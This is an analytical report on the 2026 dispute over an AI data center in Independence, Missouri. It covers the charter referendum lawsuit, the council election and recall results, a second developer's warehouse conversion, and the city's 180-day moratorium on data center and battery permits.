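The IPP plant would do little to meet IPL's other needs, because the city planned it around Nebius. On June 22, 2026, at the study session where the council discussed the moratorium, IPL staff presented an analysis of the city's current and projected capacity. According to Govly, they said Independence needed more capacity to support economic growth, and they discussed renewing contracts and expanding power plants. Govly's summary gives no figures, so it doesn't show how large the shortage is or when it would begin.

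Some of the need for new capacity would exist without any data centers. For a utility with a winter peak of 200 MW, the increase in the winter margin from 15 to 36 percent requires another 42 MW, even if the utility gains no customers. The summer margin was 12 percent in 2022 and will rise to 17 percent in 2029, according to the Southwest Power Pool.

In August, with Patmos also seeking power, City Manager Troy Anderson told Ledonne that the issue facing the city was "not necessarily land use concerns" but "more utility-related". He asked whether the city's utilities could keep supporting growth, particularly in industry, over the next decade.

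If Anderson is right, zoning can solve only part of the problem. Keeping a data center 500 feet from homes, as the city was then proposing, may reduce noise for the neighbors but doesn't add generating capacity. The council has more direct control through IPL's power contracts. A pause on applications at least gives IPL time to work out how much it can supply before more developers ask.

### The status of the plant

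Progress on the plant is harder to follow than progress on the campus. In April 2026 ConstructConnect listed the plant as a conceptual design with no identified architect. The listing, updated in May, gave June 2026 as the expected start of construction and 2029 as the completion date, but the project's contacts had not confirmed any of this. Since then, no clear public sign has emerged that work has begun or that the state has issued the air permit a gas plant of this size would need. A late start would make it hard for the first phase to meet its October 2027 date, and IPL would have to rely on its interim suppliers for longer.

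The residents' lawsuit that Weakley reported in August seeks to halt the campus, not the power plant. Peters reported an October 22 hearing, but it is unclear how the judge ruled. An order stopping the campus could still leave IPP without the customer it is building for. IPL's financial risk would then depend on how much of its 20-year commitment the Nebius guarantee covers.

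## The blocked petition and the change in the council

Residents organized mostly through a Facebook group called "Stop the AI Data Center in Independence". Rachel Gonzalez became its co-administrator in early January 2026, KCUR reported, and Misty Vaughn was another leader. On February 10, more than 200 people filled St. Mark's United Methodist Church to hear from the group and question officials. Mayor Rory Rowland and Assistant City Manager Charlie Dissell came, along with council members Bridget McCandless, Jared Fears and John Perkins. Perkins told KCUR that he still had to look at the legal agreements and the water and power use before deciding. All three council members voted for the tax breaks on March 2 and were no longer on the council by the end of September.

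The opponents knocked on doors, urged people to call their council members and stood outside polling places during the February primary. They planned to petition for a citywide vote if the council approved the incentives anyway.

The group's size is a poor measure of local opinion. It grew from nearly 3,000 members at the time of the council vote to more than 117,000 a month later, but Independence has about 70,000 registered voters. Many of the later members must have lived elsewhere or been unable to vote in the city. The number of petition signatures better shows how many residents were involved.

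### The referendum dispute

The city charter, published by the City of Independence (2025), lets voters reject some ordinances by referendum. The process has three steps:

1. Within ten days of the council's vote, at least 100 registered voters file a notice that they intend to circulate a petition.
2. Within 30 days of the vote, they submit signatures from 5 percent of the city's registered voters.
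3. If the election board finds enough valid signatures, the council must repeal the ordinance or put it on the ballot.

KCUR put the number of signatures needed at about 3,700. Palmer, in *Residents file lawsuit against Independence after city rejects petition*, gives 3,488, or 5 percent of the voters registered for the February primary. The group filed its notice on March 3, the day after the council vote, and the city rejected the petition on March 5. Gonzalez, Vaughn and a third resident, Kharma Magers, sued on March 9. They asked for a writ of mandamus, a court order that makes an official carry out a duty, to force the city clerk to approve the petition.

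Two sections of the charter were in dispute. Section 2.22 lists eight kinds of ordinance that take effect as soon as the council passes them, including emergency measures, tax levies and "any ordinance relating to a specific contract". All other ordinances normally take effect on the eleventh day, but a notice from 100 voters delays them until the thirty-first.

Under Section 7.2, voters can reject any ordinance except one that takes effect immediately. The same sentence adds that, "however", if 100 voters file a notice within ten days of the passage of "any such ordinance", the ordinance takes effect after 31 days and is subject to a referendum.

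Palmer reports in *Independence judge promises ruling by end of week in residents' lawsuit* that the residents' attorney, David Whipple, argued that the "however" overrides the exception. This reading takes "any such ordinance" to mean the kind just mentioned, which takes effect at once. According to KCUR's *Independence says residents can't force a public vote* (2026), Gonzalez had also made a simpler argument to the city clerk, that the charter exempts emergency measures from referendums and the council had not passed this ordinance as an emergency.

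Gonzalez's argument fails because emergencies are only one of the eight exempt categories. Whipple's is better and fits the grammar of Section 7.2 read alone. But the charter requires a notice from 100 voters for every referendum. If that notice removed the exemption, the exemption would never protect anything, and 100 people could delay an emergency ordinance or a tax levy for a month. Section 7.3 also refers to the notice "as provided in paragraph (2) of Section 2.22", which is the paragraph on ordinary ordinances.

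The city relied mainly on the contract clause. It also argued that the Missouri Constitution bars referendums on laws that take effect immediately, and that the ordinance was exempt because it authorized bonds. The bond argument looks weaker, because the list in Section 2.22 includes notes issued in anticipation of bonds but not the bonds themselves. In a filing quoted by Palmer in *Independence responds to residents' lawsuit over council-approved AI data center*, the city also defended the exemption by arguing that companies that sign contracts with a city "need the certainty that comes with immediate approval".

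Jackson County Circuit Judge Jennifer Phillips ruled for the city on March 25, two days after a 50-minute hearing. She found that the ordinance took effect immediately and was not subject to a referendum "by the plain language of the City Charter", Palmer reported. She also ended a temporary order she had left in place while considering the case. The charter sentence is badly drafted and less plain than she said, but her reading makes better sense of the charter as a whole. The residents also had the harder case to make, since the city argued that a writ of mandamus requires a clear and unequivocal right.

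By then the group had collected more than 2,000 signatures, according to KCUR's *Judge says Independence residents can't force vote on data center tax breaks* (2026). With about a week left, it was on pace to finish with roughly 2,700, well short of either target, although Whipple expected it to collect enough and the lawsuit had asked for more time. Gonzalez said the group was considering an appeal, but no report of one being filed has appeared since. The council could still have put the tax breaks on the ballot voluntarily but did not.

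Tax incentives nearly always come with a contract, so the contract exemption lets the council shield almost any of them from a referendum. Changes to the zoning code are not exempt. The charter's wording suggests that residents could have tried to force a vote on the 2024 data center amendment by filing a notice within ten days.

### The April election

The opponents turned to the April 7 city election, less than two weeks after the ruling. Rowland was not running again. McCandless was running for mayor instead of defending her at-large seat, and Fears was seeking reelection to the other at-large seat.

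McCandless's opponent, Kevin King, was a former union leader who had never held office. He supported the data center too, but signed the referendum petition and believed the project should go to a public vote, according to KCUR's *New Independence mayor wants more transparency after data center fight* (2026). He criticized the council for poor communication and for not getting a better deal, and visited residents on Bly Road, beside the site. Many of the unions that wanted the data center endorsed him.

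Four candidates ran for the two at-large seats. Jackie Dorman, a realtor, was the only one fully opposed to the project. Cody Atkinson generally supported it but promised to hold the city to its conservation commitments and wanted to spend some of the new revenue on animal services. Fears defended his vote. Lucy Young, a former council member, also supported the data center and had clashed with its opponents at meetings and online.

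Accounts differ on whether the opposition group backed Atkinson. Palmer counts him among the group's preferred candidates in *Lingering anger in Independence over data center drives voter turnout, council turnover*. Government Technology's *Data Center Opposition Impacts Elections in Missouri City*, a reprint of a Kansas City Star article, describes a campaign for King and Dorman in which volunteers made videos, knocked on doors and drove voters to the polls.

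The table shows official results from the Jackson County Election Board's *Election Summary Report* (2026) for the February primary and its report of the same name for the April election. Voters could choose two at-large candidates, so the at-large percentages are shares of votes, not of voters.

| Candidate | February 3 | April 7 |
|---|---|---|
| **Mayor** | | |
| Kevin King | 2,054 (25.7%) | 7,784 (60.2%) |
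| Bridget McCandless | 3,403 (42.6%) | 5,081 (39.3%) |
| Mike Huff | 1,756 (22.0%) | – |
| Brice Stewart | 783 (9.8%) | – |
| **At-large council, two seats** | | |
| Cody Atkinson | 3,046 (22.8%) | 6,994 (31.0%) |
| Jackie Dorman | 2,213 (16.6%) | 6,093 (27.0%) |
| Jared Fears | 3,323 (24.9%) | 5,112 (22.7%) |
| Lucy Young | 3,095 (23.2%) | 4,237 (18.8%) |
| Charline Gray | 1,660 (12.4%) | – |

King took office on April 20. Atkinson and Dorman won the council seats, and Fears missed keeping his by 981 votes.

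### How much the data center mattered

The people involved mostly agreed that the data center affected the election. Fears wrote that it was "undoubtedly a factor" in his defeat, though he still thought he had voted the right way, according to KCUR's *After these Independence councilmembers supported an AI data center, voters ousted them* (2026). King thought it had played a role in his win. Turnout in the mayoral race was 37 percent higher than in 2022 and the highest since at least 2014. Across the state, voters in Festus voted out every incumbent council member after a data center deal.

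But the swing against McCandless was smaller than it first looks. Much of the coverage noted that she had beaten King by 17 points in the February primary, before the council approved the tax breaks. About 57 percent of primary voters had chosen someone else, though, and her share fell by only about three points between the two elections. King may have won largely by picking up voters who had preferred Huff or Stewart. Stewart had finished last in the primary, a month before he voted against the tax breaks, so the issue evidently hadn't helped every skeptical candidate.

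The at-large race is better evidence. Fears and Young finished first and second in February and third and fourth in April. Their combined share dropped from 48 percent to 41 percent even though April had one fewer candidate. The backlash may already have lowered their February share, since opponents were campaigning outside the polls that day. No exit poll separates the effect of the data center from everything else, but Fears lost a seat by fewer than a thousand votes, and the data center could easily have been the reason.

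The results are less clearly a vote against the data center itself. No mayoral candidate opposed the campus, and the at-large candidate with the most votes broadly supported it. King and Dorman had both attacked how the city handled the project, and Vaughn told KCUR that the controversy had become a symbol of wider frustration about transparency and accountability. Anger over the process seems to explain the results better than majority opposition to the project would.

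Other issues included the city's budget problems, its change of city managers and its search for a police chief. One voter, Dennis Smith, told KSHB (2026) that a city without strong leadership would lose every opportunity. The regional realtors' association also supported Dorman, according to KCRAR (2026). On the same day, 73 percent of voters approved a ballot question from the Independence School District, which had backed Nebius, so the anger did not extend to every institution that had supported the company.

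### The recall of John Perkins

Perkins was not up for election in April, but the charter lets voters recall a council member partway through a term. Organizers need signatures from 8 percent of the district's registered voters. Palmer (2026) reported in *Independence Councilman John Perkins to face recall vote after successful petition* that they had enough by June 10. On July 6, the day it approved the moratorium, the council set the recall election for September 1, Palmer (2026) reported in *Independence councilman faces September recall vote over data center support*.

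Perkins lost the recall vote 1,120 to 526, or 68 percent to 32 percent, according to the Jackson County Election Board's *Statement of Votes Cast* (2026). He had won five council elections since 1996 and had represented the 1st District since 2016. KCUR's *Independence's AI data center decision cost another council member his seat* (2026) reports that his recall was the first of a council member in the city's history. KSHB's *Independence councilman recalled by voters in his district* (2026) describes it as probably the first of 25 recall efforts over data centers nationwide to reach the ballot.

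The margin was wide, but turnout was under 12 percent. Eight percent of the district's 14,250 registered voters is 1,140, so removing Perkins took about as many votes as the petition took signatures. The recall shows that his opponents were well organized and few people turned out to defend him, but it is weak evidence of what the other 88 percent thought.

The campaign was about more than Nebius. Organizers felt that Perkins had not engaged enough with the district before the March vote. McKenna Cobb, the recall committee's treasurer, told Palmer in *What comes next after Independence voters recall Councilman John Perkins* that residents kept bringing up roads and bridges, and that this part of the city had long been underserved. Perkins said he had no regrets. Former mayor Eileen Weir supported him and started an online petition for him, according to the recall organizers' petition page,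 *Recall Council Member John Perkins*.

The recall election cost the city about $164,000, or roughly $100 per vote. City Manager Troy Anderson said he would recommend filling the seat through a primary on February 2, 2027, and an election on April 6, when Independence could share the cost with other jurisdictions. That would leave the council with six members for more than half a year.

### The councils of March and July

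The television station KCTV5, quoted in Tony's Kansas City's *Independence Passes Data Center Crackdown* (2026), said that voters removed two councilors who supported the project and recalled another. This is nearly right, but McCandless lost a race for a different office, and Perkins was still on the council when it approved the moratorium. By July, only three of the seven seats had new members.

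| Seat | March 2 | Vote on the tax breaks | July 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor | Rory Rowland | No | Kevin King, who supported the project but wanted a public vote |
| At large (two seats) | Bridget McCandless, Jared Fears | Yes, both | Cody Atkinson, generally supportive; Jackie Dorman, opposed |
| 1st District | John Perkins | Yes | John Perkins |
| District with the Nebius site | Brice Stewart | No | Brice Stewart |
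| The other two districts | Two members | Yes, both | Not on the April ballot |

The July council probably still leaned 5-2 in favor of the Nebius project. The election replaced a mayor who had voted no with one who supported the project, and two members who had voted yes with one supporter and one opponent. New members alone therefore can't explain the moratorium. It passed unanimously, so unless members were absent, Perkins and the two other district members who had approved the tax breaks also voted for it.

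The Nebius project's supporters on the council may have backed the pause because they feared the voters. Two of their colleagues had lost in April, and the date of Perkins's recall election was on the same night's agenda. But the timing doesn't prove the motive, and they gave up little by backing the pause, because it exempted Nebius. They could believe that the first data center was good for Independence and still want better rules, or more certainty about electricity, before accepting another from Patmos.

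## The Patmos warehouse conversion

Patmos, the second developer, is a privately owned company based in Kansas City that sells hosting "free from Big Tech censorship". It operates four data centers in Kansas City, Dallas and Phoenix. In June 2026 it had a contract to buy a warehouse at 2500 South Little Blue Parkway, about two miles from the Nebius campus, and planned to convert it into a data center for $107 million. *Patmos Plans Data Center in Independence, Missouri, Amid Moratorium Debate* (Oladimeji, 2026) attributes these details to the Kansas City Star. The seller is NorthPoint, which also sold Nebius its land.

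The warehouse is Building A2 of EastGate, a one-story building built in 2024 on 26 acres. Its two tenants are the nonprofit Community Services League and Fort Connect, a program for Fort Osage High School students. Patmos would put the computers on one side of the building, keep both tenants and give them more room. The front would look much as it does now, and a screened equipment yard would go behind the building, away from the parkway.

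Patmos' page for residents, *A community conversation in Independence*, calls the project a "Technology Campus" and contrasts it with a traditional data center. The city code defines data centers broadly and does not make this distinction, even if the building also contains a classroom.

### The plan in numbers

The first phase would draw up to 17.5 MW from IPL. Patmos says the building could eventually support about 40 MW of computing equipment, or about 52 MW including cooling and other overhead. If the same ratio holds in the first phase, about 13.5 of the 17.5 MW would power the computers.

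The $107 million comes from building permit applications, according to Data Center Map's *Patmos Independence*. It probably covers only the first phase, which Patmos says will cost more than $100 million, including about $60 million for labor. That works out to roughly $6 million per megawatt, compared with about $8 million for the land and buildings at the Nebius campus. A lower cost is plausible for a developer that starts with a finished building. The $107 million probably excludes the computers, which can cost far more than the building.

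Patmos expects to employ about ten infrastructure engineers on site at first. They would start at $80,000 to $90,000 a year, and senior engineers and site managers would earn $125,000 to more than $175,000. Contractors would provide security and maintenance.

The company also says it is "not pursuing any local subsidies or tax abatements". According to the city's projections for Nebius, property tax on $100 million of computing equipment would normally total about $4.4 million over the equipment's life, and Nebius will pay a tenth of that. Without an abatement, the owner of the equipment in the Patmos building would pay the full tax. Patmos could still seek Missouri's sales tax exemption for data centers, because its statement covers only local incentives.

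Patmos estimates that the first phase would bring IPL about $1 million a month at full use. About $1.2 million a year of that would go to the city's general fund. Per megawatt, that is nearly twice what the city expects from Nebius, perhaps because Patmos says it would pay the full standard rates. Patmos would also pay for the grid upgrades it needs.

### The connection to Nebius

Nebius is the main tenant of Patmos's data center in the former Kansas City Star printing plant, and Patmos calls Nebius its first major client in the United States. Residents therefore had good reason to ask whether the warehouse was an extension of the Nebius campus. Patmos says Nebius "has no involvement" in the warehouse.

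Patmos says it has a long-term agreement with another tenant, which it describes as a recognizable American internet infrastructure company that favors a free and open internet. That description rules out Nebius, which is based in Amsterdam. Patmos has not named the tenant, so outsiders cannot verify the description.

Patmos began talking to NorthPoint in November 2025, just before Nebius completed its own purchase. The timing doesn't establish whether Patmos and Nebius coordinated. They could have, but NorthPoint was marketing the whole industrial park, and Patmos, a Kansas City data center company, could easily have learned about EastGate without Nebius. No public evidence contradicts Patmos's statement.

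### Whether the project is small

Patmos presents the project as much smaller than the data centers that worry people. The table compares it with the Nebius campus. The figures for homes use the city's ratio of 2 kilowatts per home, and the water figure for the full Patmos project assumes water use would grow in proportion to power.

| | Patmos, first phase | Patmos, full size | Nebius |
|---|---|---|---|
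| Power | 17.5 MW | about 52 MW | about 800 MW |
| Equivalent number of homes | 8,750 | 26,000 | 400,000 |
| Water per day | under about 10,000 gallons | under about 30,000 gallons | about 3,900 gallons, including refills |
| Permanent jobs on site | about 10 | not stated | 125 to 130 |

On electricity, the claim is right in comparison with Nebius, since Patmos would draw only about 6.5 percent as much power even at full size. But the full project would add almost a quarter to the roughly 216 MW that the city itself uses. Under the regional grid's winter reserve rule, IPL would need about 24 MW of capacity to serve the first phase and 71 MW to serve the whole project. The rules adopted in October class a data center as "major" at 5 MW, according to a KCTV5 report quoted by Tony's Kansas City, and the first phase alone is three and a half times that size.

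The company's record in Kansas City gives some reason for caution about its power figures. In advertising to customers, Patmos (2024) announced the printing plant as a billion-dollar project of more than 100 MW. Its page to reassure Independence residents describes the same site as a 25 MW retrofit. The smaller figure may cover only the part in use so far, or the original plan may have shrunk. The printing plant stands on five acres, so the 26 acres in Independence would not by themselves limit the project to 52 MW. The electricity supply is a more likely limit.

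Patmos would exceed Nebius only in water use. The secondary and tertiary loops of its cooling system are closed, but the primary loop removes some heat by evaporating water. Patmos says this would take less than about 10,000 gallons a day at 17.5 MW. By the City of Independence's figures, that is up to two and a half times as much water as the whole Nebius campus would use, including the yearly refilling of the campus's closed loops, although the campus would draw 46 times as much power.

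The Patmos figure doesn't appear to include refilling, but that would add little. The first fill would take about 160,000 gallons. If Patmos replaced 20 percent of that each year, as Nebius expects to, it would need fewer than 90 gallons a day. It would be more useful to know how much water the evaporative loop would send to the sewer. Minerals build up as water evaporates, so operators usually have to drain some of it regularly. Patmos says its closed loops do not routinely discharge and that a contractor would take away anything that leaked, but it doesn't give a discharge figure for the evaporative loop.

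This water use would not strain the city's supply. Ten thousand gallons is about 6 percent of what the city's largest retail customer uses in a day, and 30,000 would be less than a fifth. Patmos lists "low water impact" among the ways its model differs from large data centers, but the large data center nearby plans to use less water than Patmos.

The noise claims are harder to judge. Patmos would put the chillers indoors and says nobody outside would hear them. Baxtel's *Patmos*, a listing in a data center directory, places cooling systems as well as generators in the outdoor compound. Both may be correct, since a building with indoor chillers can still need outdoor fans to release the heat. In that case, the promise about the chillers wouldn't cover all the cooling noise.

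Patmos expects its diesel backup generators, fitted with mufflers, to produce about 93.6 decibels at 23 feet, which it compares to a riding lawnmower. Sound from a single source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so one generator would still produce about 61 decibels at 1,000 feet, roughly the level of conversation. Patmos says that distance and topography would keep nearby residents from hearing the generators. Unless the homes are very far away, the hills would have to block much of the sound. The noise would be rare, because Patmos plans to run the generators only during outages and for limited monthly tests, which would take place during business hours and after school.

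The jobs look least impressive when compared with what the city once expected from the same land. KCUR reported that Mayor Rory Rowland anticipated 5,000 jobs when NorthPoint signed its deal in 2022, an average of 250 in each of about 20 buildings. That forecast was optimistic, the park would take decades to fill, and Patmos says it would be using space that is now underused. Patmos would also employ more people per megawatt than Nebius, but ten engineers are still few for a building of this kind.

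### When Patmos applied

A week after the council's June 22 study session on a moratorium, Oladimeji reported that Monica Brisimitzakis, the company's vice president of strategic growth, considered the project already underway and said a moratorium would not affect it.

The city's pause exempted projects that developers had already submitted, so Patmos needed only to have applied for a permit by July 6 to be exempt. It almost certainly had. The $107 million figure was public by June 29, and if it came from permit applications, as Data Center Map indicates, Patmos had filed at least one by then. Baxtel also reports that the project entered the city's permitting process before the moratorium, so its review could continue. Patmos tells residents that it has "submitted and paid for the necessary permits" but doesn't give a date.

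The available evidence is consistent with the company applying in either the spring or the last week of June. A spring application would show that it was following its own schedule, while a late June one would suggest that it hurried to apply before the pause.

The City of Independence names Nebius as exempt in its answers about the moratorium but doesn't mention Patmos. It is also unclear how much of the Patmos project the exemption covers. If the applications describe only the 17.5 MW phase, Patmos will need further permits for the other two-thirds of its potential 52 MW load, and the city could treat those as new applications under the October rules.

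Patmos made its case to residents after it had applied. It held a webinar at short notice, which it later conceded was "not ideal", and then invited people to a town hall with barbecue and a question-and-answer session on July 30, more than three weeks into the moratorium. The questions on its page suggest that residents were worried about privacy as well as power and water. In one answer, Patmos denies any link to Flock, a company that makes license plate cameras, and says it takes no federal contracts that put privacy at risk.

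Residents got information from these meetings earlier than many of Nebius's neighbors had, but they had no formal say because data centers were still a by-right use when Patmos applied.

### Why the council voted on a lease

The council eventually voted on the lease for the Patmos project, though not on the zoning. On October 19 it postponed a decision on an ordinance connected with the project (Palmer, 2026, *Independence City Council postpones decision on 2nd data center project*). A vote on the lease was on the agenda for November 16, but the council postponed it until December (Ledonne, 2026, *Independence neighbors share data center frustration as city delays decision*). The council approved the lease transfer on December 7 (KSHB, 2026, *Independence City Council approves lease transfer for Patmos Data Center project*). The ordinance postponed in October was most likely this lease transfer.

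A council vote on a lease is odd here because Patmos had a contract to buy the building, and a buyer normally receives a deed from the seller without asking the city. The most likely explanation is that the building is already under a Chapter 100 arrangement like the one for Nebius. NorthPoint would then be selling Patmos its place as the city's tenant, and the city, as landlord, would have to accept the change.

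This explanation fits both the purchase and the lease, but it remains unconfirmed. KCUR's account of the 2022 agreement with NorthPoint covers the rezoning and $4.9 million in road improvements but doesn't mention Chapter 100. The city describes EastGate as "owned by NorthPoint", although people often call the company the owner under these arrangements even when the city holds the title. The text of the lease would show whether the explanation is correct.

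If the building does have a Chapter 100 lease, Patmos could truthfully say that it isn't pursuing a tax abatement and still take over one that NorthPoint obtained. The abatement's value would depend on how many years remain and what payments the lease requires. A lease written for a warehouse would probably not cover the computers, and most of the taxable value in a data center is in its equipment. Patmos or its tenant could therefore still owe far more tax, relative to the size of the project, than Nebius will.

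The arrangement would also explain why the council had less power to withhold consent than to deny a special use permit. A landlord can refuse a new tenant only on grounds the lease allows, and commercial leases often forbid unreasonable refusals. NorthPoint might also have been able to pay off the bonds, take the title and sell the building without the council's consent, though it would have lost any remaining abatement. The council could have used the vote to bargain with Patmos, but it may not have been able to stop the project.

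The approval came seven weeks after the first postponement. Patmos expects to build the first phase in five or six months once it has its permits, so if the city issued them in January 2027, the data center could open that summer. Baxtel lists the site for 2027, with expansion through 2028.

Baxtel says the project depends on getting enough power from the city or generating it on site, and the lease transfer doesn't supply that power. Patmos has told residents that it will not use generators as its main source of power. If it keeps that promise, the size of the data center will depend on how much power IPL can deliver.

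## What the council approved on July 6, 2026

Brice Stewart, who represents the district where Nebius is building, proposed the moratorium at a study session on June 22, 2026. He wanted to give staff 180 days to review the zoning rules and perhaps require a special use permit, and therefore a council vote, for each data center. A week earlier, speakers at a council meeting had asked for a one-year moratorium on the Nebius tax abatement, according to Govly's *City Council Meeting 6/15/26* (2026). Stewart's proposal did not affect Nebius.

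The residents and others who spoke on June 22 supported a moratorium. They worried about the effects of hyperscale data centers on the city's infrastructure and environment, and argued that clearer rules would protect residents and help the economy grow. Govly's summary mentions no speaker against the idea. Opponents did speak at a Jackson County hearing on a similar measure. According to The Beacon's notes, they said that people exaggerated the water and energy problems, especially on social media, and that the technology was changing fast enough to ease them. They also said that delay would deprive the county of jobs, tax revenue and better uses for low-value land. Independence had less to lose from a pause because it had already secured the largest project proposed there.

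The council passed the resolution unanimously on July 6, as Palmer reported in *‘A good start’* (2026). Govly's summary had given July 20 as the expected date, and no public explanation for the earlier vote has emerged. The council usually meets on the first and third Mondays of the month, so July 6 and July 20 were the first two regular meetings after the study session. The council may have planned to discuss the resolution at the first and vote at the second, or the summary may have the date wrong.

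The council also had good reason to hurry, because until it voted, anyone with suitable industrial land could still apply under the old rules. Stewart's proposal was a warning that they might soon lose that chance. Waiting until July 20 would have extended the period from 14 days to 28. Patmos said publicly in late June that a moratorium would not affect its project, so at least one developer was following the discussion.

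City staff had begun writing new data center and battery rules before the council voted. The Planning Commission took up a full draft on July 14, eight days after the vote. If the city gave 15 days' notice of that hearing, it had scheduled the hearing by June 29. The commission voted 6-2 against recommending the draft because members wanted more information, according to Govly's *Planning Commission 7/14/26* (2026), and urged the city to use the moratorium to improve it. The moratorium therefore mainly kept new applications out while the city finished the rules.

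### What the pause stops

In its press release, the City of Independence describes a moratorium on the "acceptance, processing and issuance" of certain permits, licenses and applications. Because the city stopped accepting applications, developers could not use a filing date during the moratorium to argue that the old rules should govern their projects. They could have made that argument if the council had blocked only the issuance of permits.

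The press release and the city's FAQ don't reproduce the resolution, give its number or list the "certain" permits. For a by-right data center, these would presumably include the site plan, the building permit and the business license. Jackson County's ordinance is more specific, covering rezoning applications, conditional and special use permits, site plans and building permits, according to *Missouri Moratoria* (2026), an inventory of local pauses in the state. Listing the permits helps avoid disputes over early steps such as grading, which a developer can sometimes begin before anyone knows what the building will be.

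The moratorium used the city code's broad definition of a data center, so a small web hosting firm had to wait as long as a hyperscale developer. That was crude, but it probably did little harm over six months. A size limit would also have forced the council to settle one of the questions it wanted to study.

The published terms for battery sites are even shorter. Government Technology's *County Near Kansas City Considers Data Center Zoning Change* describes them as facilities that capture energy from various sources and store it in batteries. That description fits a stand-alone site connected to the grid, but it is less clear whether the city would also have held up a permit for a large backup battery at a hospital or factory.

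The published terms also don't mention power contracts or tax incentives. A developer could apparently spend the six months buying land and negotiating with IPL, as long as it didn't apply for a permit. That omission is significant if electricity is the real limit on growth, as City Manager Troy Anderson suggested in August. But large power contracts need council approval, so a developer could not have secured one without the council's knowledge.

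### When it ends

The 180-day moratorium ends on Saturday, January 2, 2027, if it starts the day after the vote, or on January 1 if July 6 counts as the first day. Either way, the first working day afterward is Monday, January 4. Ledonne reported that the pause would last until January. Neither the press release nor the FAQ gives a start date, so the end date would shift if the resolution sets a different one.

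The city says it may extend the moratorium "if additional time is needed", and sets no limit on the number or length of extensions. It doesn't say who decides that more time is needed, but an extension would presumably take another council vote. If the council waited for its first regular meeting of the year, on January 4, the first Monday of the month, the pause would already have lapsed. A developer might be able to file an application over that weekend or on the Monday itself. To avoid a gap, the council would need to vote in December or call a special meeting.

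The city could also end the moratorium early. It passed its new zoning rules on October 5, the 91st day. *Amid moratorium, Independence passes new rules for data center, battery storage zoning* (Palmer, 2026) described the moratorium as still in effect. The city had by then finished the zoning part of its review, but it had promised to look at other subjects as well.

### Exempt is not the same as approved

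The City of Independence exempted from the moratorium any project that a developer had already submitted or that the city had already authorized or approved. Any one of these was enough, so a project was exempt if its developer had already filed papers, even if the city had not yet made a decision on it.

An exemption means only that the city continues to review the application. According to the press release, submitting an application "does not automatically mean a project has been approved", and every project under review must still meet the city's requirements before it gets a permit. An exempt project's chance of approval depends on the type of permission it needs. For a by-right project, staff can apply only the four tests in the site plan rules, so a developer with a competent plan can expect approval. Approval is much less certain if the council must vote. Patmos had almost certainly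 filed before July 6, but the council still postponed decisions connected with its project in October and November.

Three applicants show how the rule works in practice.

The city names the Nebius campus as exempt in both documents. By July 6 the company had its land, zoning, power contract and tax agreement, and it had broken ground. But it was building in phases over three to five years, so it presumably still had to apply for many building permits. The city's statement that the moratorium "does not apply" to Nebius makes sense only if the exemption covers the whole project, including permits the company had not yet requested.

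Suppose a company submitted a site plan for a data center on June 25, three days after the study session. Staff can still review the plan during the pause, and if it passes, the Community Development Director can approve it in, say, August. The company then needs a building permit. If the exemption covers whole projects, as it does for Nebius, the company can apply at once. If it covers only the papers the company had filed by July 6, the company has to wait until January. Its site plan would probably still be valid then, because the approval lasts 12 months, but the October rules would be in force and the city might try to apply them.

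The city says it will review projects that applied before the vote according to "their specific status in the City's formal process" and the requirements of the moratorium, which leaves it room to decide each case individually. It describes exempt projects both as "previously submitted" and as "already in the City's formal review process". An incomplete application might fit the first description but not the second. A project whose developer had only met with staff to discuss the rules would probably fit neither, because that meeting comes before filing.

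A developer that brings a site plan to the city on August 3 cannot file it until January 2, 152 days later. By then, the October ordinance requires council approval for any data center of more than five megawatts, so a large project can no longer proceed by right. If the city had accepted the plan in August, the developer could at least have argued that the old rules applied.

The June and August developers might own neighboring lots and propose identical buildings, differing only in when they filed. The public study session gave the June developer a reason to file quickly. The council could have reduced this effect by exempting only projects that already had a permit or an approved plan, but it would then have had to explain to applicants who had followed the rules why their paperwork no longer counted.

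### What the city said it would study

The two city documents give overlapping lists of subjects. Together they cover:

- zoning and development rules, which determine where a data center can go and whether the council votes on it
- building and fire standards, which apply to the structure, its electrical equipment and its batteries
- business licensing, which the City of Independence lists in its FAQ and which could give the city some control over a data center after it opens
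- state regulations
- infrastructure, presumably including the power supply that IPL staff had presented on June 22
- public safety and "other potential impacts"

State regulations belong on the list because they can limit what a city may require. In April, the Missouri House was discussing guidelines for how much water and energy data centers and battery sites could use, according to Government Technology, so a city that wrote its own standards that summer risked having to revise them later.

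The list does not include tax incentives, which had caused the largest fight. Reviewing zoning, fire and licensing rules would not by itself stop a future council from offering the next developer the same 90 percent abatement as Nebius. The council later considered requiring companies that receive incentives to sign community benefit agreements, which would govern what a company must promise in return but would not limit the size of the tax break.

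The city also didn't say publicly who would carry out the review or what it would produce. Jackson County, by contrast, said that its county executive and public works department would examine the county's rules and make recommendations (Ingram's, 2026). In St. Joseph, north of Kansas City, officials agreed to hire outside help to rewrite the zoning code. The review in Independence probably fell to the Community Development staff, and the early draft shows that the lack of a formal assignment did not delay the zoning. That lack may matter more for infrastructure, because a new zoning ordinance can't replace a study of how much power IPL can supply over the next decade, and that study needs a deadline and someone responsible for it.

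### Why batteries were included

Nearly all the public argument in Independence had been about data centers. The city gave no reasons for pausing battery facilities beyond those it gave for data centers, but there are several likely ones.

The simplest explanation is that the county had already paired the two. Legislator Sean Smith's first draft for Jackson County, introduced on April 6, covered both, as did the version that passed on the day of Stewart's proposal. Independence approved the same pairing for the same 180 days. It may have borrowed the county's approach, or officials could have reached it on their own.

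Fire is a concern at both data centers and large battery sites. The battery sites mostly use lithium-ion cells. When one cell overheats, it can set off its neighbors in a chain reaction that is hard to put out, and the smoke can be toxic. Data centers also have backup batteries, which supply power for the seconds or minutes before their generators start. Speakers at the county hearing worried about how quickly crews could fight a fire at a data center, and one opposed battery storage generally. A city already rewriting its fire standards for one of these uses can sensibly cover the other.

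Data centers and battery storage are also linked through the grid. A utility that is short of power at peak times can charge batteries when demand is low and draw on them when it is high. A city that attracts very large electricity users may therefore also attract battery developers, and rules for them are easier to write before the first one applies.

This last point is also an argument against the pause. IPL had just told the council that it needed more capacity. Battery storage can provide some, and a battery site is usually quicker to build than a gas plant. But most large batteries run for only a few hours before they need recharging, so they help little in a winter storm that lasts for days. A six-month delay was therefore unlikely to harm IPL much, but a long series of extensions could.

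### Whether the council had the power to do it

Neither city document cites a statute that authorizes a moratorium. The press release refers to protecting "public health, safety and general welfare", the usual description of the police power, a government's general authority to regulate for the public good. Missouri lets cities zone land under that power. The state constitution also gives a city with its own charter, such as Independence, any power the legislature could grant to a city, unless the charter or state law takes it away.

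The legal argument for a moratorium is that if a city may write zoning rules, it should be able to keep things as they are for a short time while it writes them. Otherwise developers would rush to file as soon as a city announced a hearing, and the new rules would come too late to apply to the projects that prompted them.

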